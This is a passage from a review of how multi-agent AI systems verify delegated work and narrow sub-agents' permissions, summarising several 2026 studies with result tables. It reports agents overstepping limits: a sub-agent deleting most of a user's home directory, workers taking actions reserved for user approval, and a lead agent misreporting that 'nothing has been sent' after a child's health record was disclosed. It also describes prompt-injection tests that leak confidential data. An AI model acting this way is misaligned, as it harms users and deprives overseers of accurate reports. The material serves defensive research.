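Suppose the flight leaves Boston at 9 p.m. on 8 March and lands in Lisbon at 8:30 a.m. on 9 March. With the five-hour time difference, the journey takes 6.5 hours. If the flight agent reports the arrival date as 8 March, the calculated flight time is −17.5 hours and the check fails. After receiving feedback that the flight lands before it takes off, the agent returns to the airline page and corrects the date. The hotel agent receives only the corrected date, so it books four nights and the trip stays within budget.

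The check works because the departure time is a second piece of evidence about the arrival date. It would miss the error if an agent put both dates a day early, since the flight time would still be 6.5 hours. Opening the booking record would catch that error too.

#### Results on five benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the other agents, including the verifier. Both models are now old. The researchers evaluated the system on questions that require several news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). The planner had no access to the benchmarks' own tests.

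One comparison team had no verifier. Another had a generic verifier that judged each result against the sub-task's instruction, without specific checks.

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent, GPT-4o-mini | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Team, no verifier | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
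| Team, generic verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| Generic verifier, one round | 73.2% | 86.5% | 28.4% | 82.0% | 23.6% |
| VeriMAP, one round | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |

VeriMAP had the best score on every benchmark, but its lead over a single GPT-4.1 agent was sometimes tiny. It solved 30 of the 74 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, compared with 27 for the single agent, and 206 of the 500 Olympiads problems, compared with 204. The comparison with the team that used a generic verifier is more informative, as that team solved only 21 of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 145 of the Olympiads problems.

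One of the competition problems shows why a specific check can do better. It asks for a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

An agent answered −2 and 2 because both values make the denominator zero when the equation is solved for *a*. The generic verifier followed the same reasoning and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's check substituted both values into the original equation, which showed that −2 is always a solution. The agent then gave the correct answer, 2.

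Better checks also made replanning more useful. When a verifier accepts a wrong result, the planner does not try again. The full version of VeriMAP scored 9.5 percentage points higher than its one-round version on BigCodeBench-Hard and 9.2 points higher on Olympiads. The team with the generic verifier gained nothing from replanning on BigCodeBench-Hard and 5.4 points on Olympiads.

But checking does not explain all of the improvement. According to the paper's appendix, the one-round versions did not retry or replan after a failed check. If so, the checks' verdicts cannot explain why these versions scored 82.0% and 89.2% on GSM8K while the team without a verifier scored 57.2%. That team also passed along raw text instead of named values, which may account for part of the gap.

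#### Correct work that failed the checks

Xu and colleagues report how often the checks accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. If those percentages are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, the results for BigCodeBench-Hard were as follows:

| Solution | Generic verifier | VeriMAP |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correct and accepted | 21 | 14 |
| Correct but rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong but accepted | 53 | 17 |
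| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 27 |

The generic verifier accepted every solution, including the wrong ones. VeriMAP rejected most of the wrong solutions, but also more than half of the correct ones. Correct solutions still counted toward the benchmark score when VeriMAP's checks had rejected them. If a deployed system withheld every rejected solution, its users would receive only 14 correct ones, fewer than with the generic verifier, but 45% of the solutions they received would be correct, compared with 28% with the generic verifier.

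Requiring every check to pass makes false rejections more likely. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python checks per task on this benchmark. If each wrongly rejected 2% of correct results, independently of the others, about 25% of correct results would fail at least one check. Xu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important checks, but have not tested this.

The opposite problem dominated on Olympiads, where about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong final answers had passed their checks. The checks may still have helped, because the system keeps trying until a result passes. It can therefore correct errors that the checks detect, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that the checks cannot detect.

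### Splitting tasks until someone can check them

VeriMAP's planner writes checks for whatever sub-tasks it chooses. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof, can check each part. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the rule in a trial.

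The formula for accumulating errors shows when the rule might help. Suppose an agent gets an unchecked task wrong 10% of the time, and splitting the task produces five parts, each with a 3% error rate. If checks catch 80% of the errors and the system repairs them, the whole task fails about 3% of the time. If checks catch only 30%, it still fails about 10% of the time, despite the extra handoffs and checks.

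Even perfect checks on the parts can miss a fault in the whole, as in the file-conversion case, so the final result needs its own check.

For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent verify the work of the agent below it and pass a signed record upwards. The top agent would check its own sub-agent's work and the evidence that the sub-agent had checked the work below. A signature can prove who approved a result, but not that the approval was sound. For example, the verifier that approved gym distances after noticing they were simulated could have signed that approval.

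A record of past performance can help an orchestrator decide which results to check, as it did in the experiment where models first wrote a profile of each peer. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build up a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A trust score also reflects an agent's past results rather than its current one, so the flight agent could have an excellent record and still have copied the wrong date.

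Symbolic planners, which work out a sequence of actions from formally stated conditions, also provide exact checks. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues demonstrate one that directs language-model agents as they book a trip. After each booking, a monitor checks for contradictions with the plan and impossible schedules. If it finds either, the system updates the planner's description of the situation and makes a new plan.

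This kind of monitor could catch a hotel stay that begins before the flight lands, provided it has the correct landing time. Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that the agents reporting on the state of the world can be wrong. If the planner has only the flight's date, 8 March, it will produce a consistent plan with one hotel night too many.

### When no cheap test exists

VeriMAP did best on problems where a program could test the answer. Its planner wrote about 11 Python checks per task for Olympiads, but only one for every four tasks on MultiHopRAG, where it mostly relied on written instructions to a verifier. VeriMAP beat the generic verifier by 0.6 points on MultiHopRAG. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner instead, VeriMAP scored 55.8% and the generic verifier scored 65.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, they scored 64.6% and 79.0%, while a single Sonnet 4 agent scored 84.4%.

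Market research is harder still to check, because many of its questions have no single correct answer. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called VMAO on 25 such questions. A planner divides each question into sub-questions, and agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer up to three at a time. A verifier running the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for completeness, lists contradictions and missing points, and recommends whether to accept it.

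If there are gaps, the system retries incomplete sub-questions or adds new ones, while keeping what it has already found. It writes the final answer once 80% of the sub-questions are complete, or once half are complete and confidence is at least 75%. It also stops after three rounds, after a million tokens, or if a round improves the results by less than 5%.

| | Single agent | Fixed sequence of agents | VMAO |
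| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Quality of sources (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average tokens | 100,000 | 350,000 | 850,000 |
| Average time | 165 seconds | 420 seconds | 900 seconds |

The gains were largest on open-ended strategic questions, where a first plan is most likely to leave something out. Most corrective actions were retries of incomplete answers, so the problems came more from failed searches and tools than from poor planning.

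These scores are weak evidence that the answers were true. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can confirm that a claim has a source but cannot independently establish that the claim is correct. In the Lisbon case, VMAO's verifier could well accept "arrives Monday 8 March" as complete if it came with a link to the airline page.

The scoring may also favour VMAO. Opus 4.5 produced the initial scores for the final answers, and VMAO had used the same model to identify what was missing while it worked. Human experts reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them, usually by half a point. But they started from the model's scores and may have been reluctant to change them.

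The system stopped work on more than three quarters of the questions because progress slowed or it reached its limit on rounds or tokens, not because the results had passed the verifier's checks. Such a system should show users which parts remain incomplete, or the report may look more thoroughly checked than it was.

### What happens when other agents trust a poor summary

*MS-Eval* shows how much damage unchecked results can do, although it did not test a verifier. It compared a single agent with teams on 166 office and research tasks. The main comparison covered eight models, each able to delegate to specialised sub-agents, for a total of 1,328 pairs of runs. The team succeeded where the single agent failed in 130 pairs, and the reverse happened in 124, so delegation produced a net gain of only six successes across all the models.

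Over half of the 124 losses involved a failed, corrupted or unverified result that passed from one agent to another. In one GPT-5.6-Sol run, a sub-agent skimmed data on teaching assistants' workloads and returned a summary that omitted important information. Other sub-agents used the summary to prepare a spreadsheet, a set of notes and an email without checking it. The team failed after 41 steps, while a single agent had solved the task in 21. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell by 21.7 percentage points when it could delegate.

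In 7 of the 20 tasks that Qwen3.8-Max solved with a team but not alone, sub-agents prevented failure by checking and repairing the work. This explanation comes from reading the runs afterwards, not from adding or removing a verifier.

The benchmark also tested four ways of organising delegation, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Set-up | Failed to delegate when useful | Delegated when unnecessary |
| :- | :- | :- |
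| General sub-agents | 52.8% | 9.0% |
| Specialised sub-agents | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| Compulsory planning first | 15.7% | 61.0% |
| Expert plan supplied | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Better decisions about when to delegate did not make the results more reliable. Even with a delegation plan from human experts, the team solved about as many tasks as a single agent. It took fewer steps on the tasks it solved, but it cost about 3.2 times as much, judging from the published figures.

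### Review by the agent that delegated

A phone-control system provides the clearest evidence that checking delegated work can help. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) pairs a capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with a cheaper one, GPT-6 Luna. Sol divides a task into small goals and specifies what counts as completing each one, such as a saved expense appearing on the screen. Luna chooses each tap or swipe from a list of possible actions and reports when it has reached the goal.

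Before accepting that report, a program runs simple checks, such as whether Luna has entered all the required text. It also interrupts Luna if the screen stops changing or the work takes more than 12 actions. Sol then steps in to rescue the task. Once Luna has reported that every goal is complete, Sol compares the state of the phone with the user's original request and either ends the task or sets more goals.

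Zhang tested the system on 348 runs in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks that judges success by the final state of the device.

| Version | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Full system | 96.3% | $0.104 | 98 seconds |
| No final review | 74.4% | $0.060 | 75 seconds |
| No rescue | 60.3% | $0.045 | 57 seconds |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | $0.110 | 104 seconds |
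| Sol chooses every action, with no delegation | 79.9% | $0.600 | 146 seconds |

Removing the final review lowered the success rate by 21.9 points. Some of that loss was because the review also produces the answer when a user asks a question. Zhang therefore separately examined 254 runs that did not require an answer and in which Luna had reported every goal complete. In 56 of them only the full system succeeded, and in one only the version without review did.

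In this design, the agent that set the task inspects the phone instead of relying on Luna's report, whereas in TrustFork the sub-agent checked its own proposed change. Another advantage of ScopeAct's review is that Sol can send Luna back to finish the job. The experiment doesn't show how much a review would help if it could only accept or reject Luna's work.

Sol also wrote the goals, so it may misunderstand the user's request in the same way when it checks the result. Looking at the phone gives Sol new evidence about what Luna did, but not about what the user meant.

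### Could the same computing power do more elsewhere?

Checks use computing power that a system could instead use for a stronger model or more attempts. A fair trial would give an unchecked system the same total computing power, and none of these studies did so.

In the VeriMAP trial, the single agent had at most 20 steps for the whole task, while VeriMAP had up to 20 for each attempt at a sub-task and could retry and replan. The extra cost was only on the order of a tenth of a cent per task, but a single agent might also have improved if given several attempts. VMAO used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent it was compared with. If a typical question is representative, verification alone took about 136,000 tokens, more than the single agent used for the whole question.

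The VMAO study also did not test the system without its verifier. The fixed sequence of agents differed from VMAO in both planning and checking, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from verification.

The ScopeAct results come closest to the missing comparison. Having Sol choose every action cost nearly six times as much as the full system and completed fewer tasks. Zhang also replaced Luna with Sol and kept the rest of the design. This raised the success rate by only half a point, to 96.8%, while the cost of choosing actions rose from $0.016 to $0.351 per task. The final review added 21.9 points for about $0.04.

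The two gains have different baselines, because the version with the stronger sub-agent already had a review to correct its mistakes. Zhang did not test a stronger sub-agent without a review. Phone tasks are also unusually easy to review, since a model can often see on the screen whether the work is finished. A sub-agent doing market research leaves no such evidence, and checking its report properly may mean repeating much of the research.

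## Tests of limits on what a sub-agent may do

When checking a sub-agent's result would take as much effort as producing it, a designer can still limit the harm from a wrong result by restricting the sub-agent's actions. This second kind of safeguard does not judge whether the work is right.

### The same permissions or fewer

Delegated authority is the set of permissions that one agent passes to another along with a task: which tools it may use, which files it may read or change, whom it may contact and how much it may spend. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions that its job requires. For a chain of agents, this leads to a simple rule. A sub-agent may receive fewer permissions than the agent that delegates to it, but never more. If P₀ stands for what the user authorised and Pₖ for what an agent may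 do after k handoffs, then:

Pₖ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

The symbol ⊆ means "no broader than", so no agent, even at the end of a long chain, can do anything the user did not authorise.

In the Lisbon case, the traveller might let the orchestrator search, hold seats and rooms, and pay up to $1,400 after asking for approval. The orchestrator could let the flight agent search and hold a seat, but not pay. If the flight agent picked the wrong flight, the hold would expire and the traveller would lose nothing. The orchestrator could let the hotel agent reserve only rooms with free cancellation, so the unnecessary night would cost nothing if someone noticed it in time.

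Such limits also change how much checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $5 check prevented $20 of expected loss. If tighter permissions cut the cost of an uncaught error from $500 to $50, the same check would prevent only $2 of expected loss. The orchestrator could then check only at payment.

### What frameworks offer and orchestrators grant

Developers often have to build these limits themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared four widely used tools for building agents against eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each handoff, having them expire quickly, being able to revoke them, and enforcing them in software outside the model. The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, met one fully and five partly, but did not narrow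 permissions from one agent to the next.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides such controls, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own controls, so the analysis describes default settings rather than deployed systems.

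Even when orchestrators can set narrow permissions, they tend to give sub-agents more access than they need. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as orchestrators in 41 work scenarios. Each model had to create sub-agents and choose their tools and files. With every model, sub-agents opened on average less than half of the files they could access. The extra access did not improve the results.

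This measure compares the files a sub-agent received with the files it opened, not with the files it needed. In the audits of file reviews, agents often skipped files they should have read. If a sub-agent did the same here, it would appear to have received too many files even if it needed all of them.

Training can make the permissions granted to sub-agents more precise. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on examples of well-judged delegation, which were generated from packaged instructions that describe the tools and files each step of a job requires. On ClawArena-Team, sub-agents then used 59.5% of the files they were granted, up from 35.4%, and task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%.

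Narrower permissions probably do not explain most of the gain in task completion. When the researchers generated the examples without step-by-step procedures, the trained model still completed 53.5% of tasks, but the share of granted files that were used rose only to 38.3%. The full method, however, shows that permissions can become much narrower without making the team less effective.

### Restrictions lost in ordinary handoffs

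Limits on permissions help only if they match what the user wanted, and many systems pass on the user's restrictions only as text in the sub-agent's instructions. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed unauthorised deletions by GPT-5.6 but described them as rare, good-faith mistakes.

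The MasDrift benchmark tests whether restrictions hold when nobody is trying to break them. Each of its 600 office tasks asks for some preparation but reserves other actions for the user's approval. In one, the agents must check payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user approves. The payment tool is still available to them, so only the restriction prevents them from paying early.

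Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two to eight peers, and hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors above the workers. A program recorded whether any agent took a reserved action, and a language model judged whether the restriction had weakened or disappeared before it reached an agent that acted. The table averages the published rates for five models, each of which filled every role in its team.

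| Structure | Agents | Completed all required steps | Weakened or dropped the restriction | Took a reserved action |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | – | 0.4% |
| Peers | 2 | 87.0% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Peers | 4 | 86.3% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Peers | 8 | 85.7% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% |

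Hierarchies completed more of the work but violated far more restrictions. Most losses of restrictions occurred at the first handoff, whatever the depth, and deeper hierarchies did not lose restrictions more often. But deeper hierarchies had more workers that could act on a faulty brief. Three-level teams made about 50 to 90 tool calls per task, compared with 5 to 7 for a single agent.

The prompts may also explain part of the gap. Workers in the hierarchies were told to complete their briefs "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, while peers were not. Supervisors were told to include the user's restrictions in every brief, so reminding them was not enough.

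The figures for lost restrictions are the least certain. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounts for most of the average, and its token totals imply that it ran about 200 tasks, not 600. For two other models, the published counts of lost restrictions do not match the published rates.

#### A strong lead with cheaper workers

The researchers also built teams in which GPT-5.6 Sol led and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did everything else, a common way to save money. Averaged over the four hierarchies, the mixed team violated restrictions more often than a team made up entirely of either model.

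| Lead | Other agents | Weakened or dropped the restriction | Took a reserved action |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often dropped the restriction when it rewrote the task, but workers running Sol usually avoided the restricted action anyway, while workers running Nano did not. A developer who tested only Sol would have missed this problem. In the all-Nano team, passing on the restriction more faithfully would not have prevented most violations, because the restriction had already reached the workers.

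In one of the mixed team's runs, a clinic wanted a nurse to review a child's immunisation record before anything went to the school. The lead included this condition in its brief, but a supervisor below it forwarded an empty message, and two workers then sent the record to the school. Another branch of the team, which had received the condition, stopped at a draft. The lead told the user in its final report that "nothing has been sent", so anyone who relied on the report would have had no reason to look for the disclosure.

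### Where to keep the rules

Xu and colleagues then tested two ways of enforcing restrictions in software. In both, a separate model reads the user's request and writes a rule for each tool that allows its use, requires approval first, or forbids it. In one design, each delegating agent passes the rules down and may tighten but not loosen them. In the other, the rules stay outside the team of agents, and the software checks every action against them directly.

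The second design asks the user for confirmation when a rule requires approval or the software is unsure. No real users took part, so the researchers approved every request automatically and later recalculated the results as if users had refused them all. The table shows results averaged across six model set-ups and the eight multi-agent structures.

| Safeguard | Completed all required steps | Took a reserved action |
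| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 92.1% | 7.3% |
| Rules narrowed at each handoff | 76.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Original rules, all requests approved | 90.4% | 3.0% |
| Original rules, all requests refused | 88.9% | Under 0.1% |

Narrowing the rules at each handoff prevented almost every violation but made the teams much less useful, with completion falling by 36.3 percentage points in the mixed team. The delegating agents could not foresee what the others would need, and in the worst case their rules blocked 54.5% of attempts at necessary actions. The requirement to narrow sets a maximum for permissions but no minimum, so an agent can follow it and still grant too little.

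Keeping the original rules outside the team had a much smaller downside, because a badly written brief could not change them. But this design depends on users to refuse the right requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Users who approve nearly every request provide little protection, although many of those requests may have deserved approval.

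### Permissions tied to a purpose

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions works better when the system knows in advance what each sub-task needs. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a grant for a particular purpose. The grant lists what kinds of data the agent may handle, what operations it may perform, where it may send data, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. When the agent delegates, the new grant must allow fewer further levels of delegation and may not be broader in any other respect.

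A program outside the model checks every proposed action against the grant. If the user cancels the task, the program cancels every grant derived from it. In the Lisbon case, a flight agent still waiting to run could then no longer hold a seat for the cancelled trip.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, including summarising contracts and reviewing code. They planted hostile instructions in the material the agents read. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. The agents also completed all 45 ordinary tasks.

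All nine leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the sub-agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard therefore stopped every leak in four workflows and none in the fifth. A separate test with scripted agents compared it with simpler safeguards:

| Safeguard | Attacked runs with a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
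| Filter that blocks confidential content | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On this test, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list. In ten other cases, a sub-agent either sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination or acted after the user had cancelled the task. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the fixed list allowed them all.

The good completion rate depends on the first grant, which came from templates for five known workflows. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The system blocked every ordinary task when they left out permission to send data. An orchestrator that has to improvise grants for an unfamiliar plan could make either mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such safeguards by wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users,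 as well as by the attacks they prevent.

### Wrong answers within the limits

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks reflect a general limit. A monitor that does not check a message's content cannot distinguish a harmless message from a harmful one with the same sender, purpose, data label and destination, so it must allow both or block both.

The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. The flight agent needs permission to report an arrival date, and that permission covers 8 March as well as 9 March. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) also notes that limits on authority do not establish whether agents carry out their tasks faithfully. The narrowing rule also does not determine which sub-agent should receive a permission. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* found that a displayed identity can influence that choice.

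Catching the wrong date still requires checking the content of the result, and very tight permissions can make that harder. Read-only access to the flight booking would add little risk and would let the hotel agent compare the dates before reserving a room.
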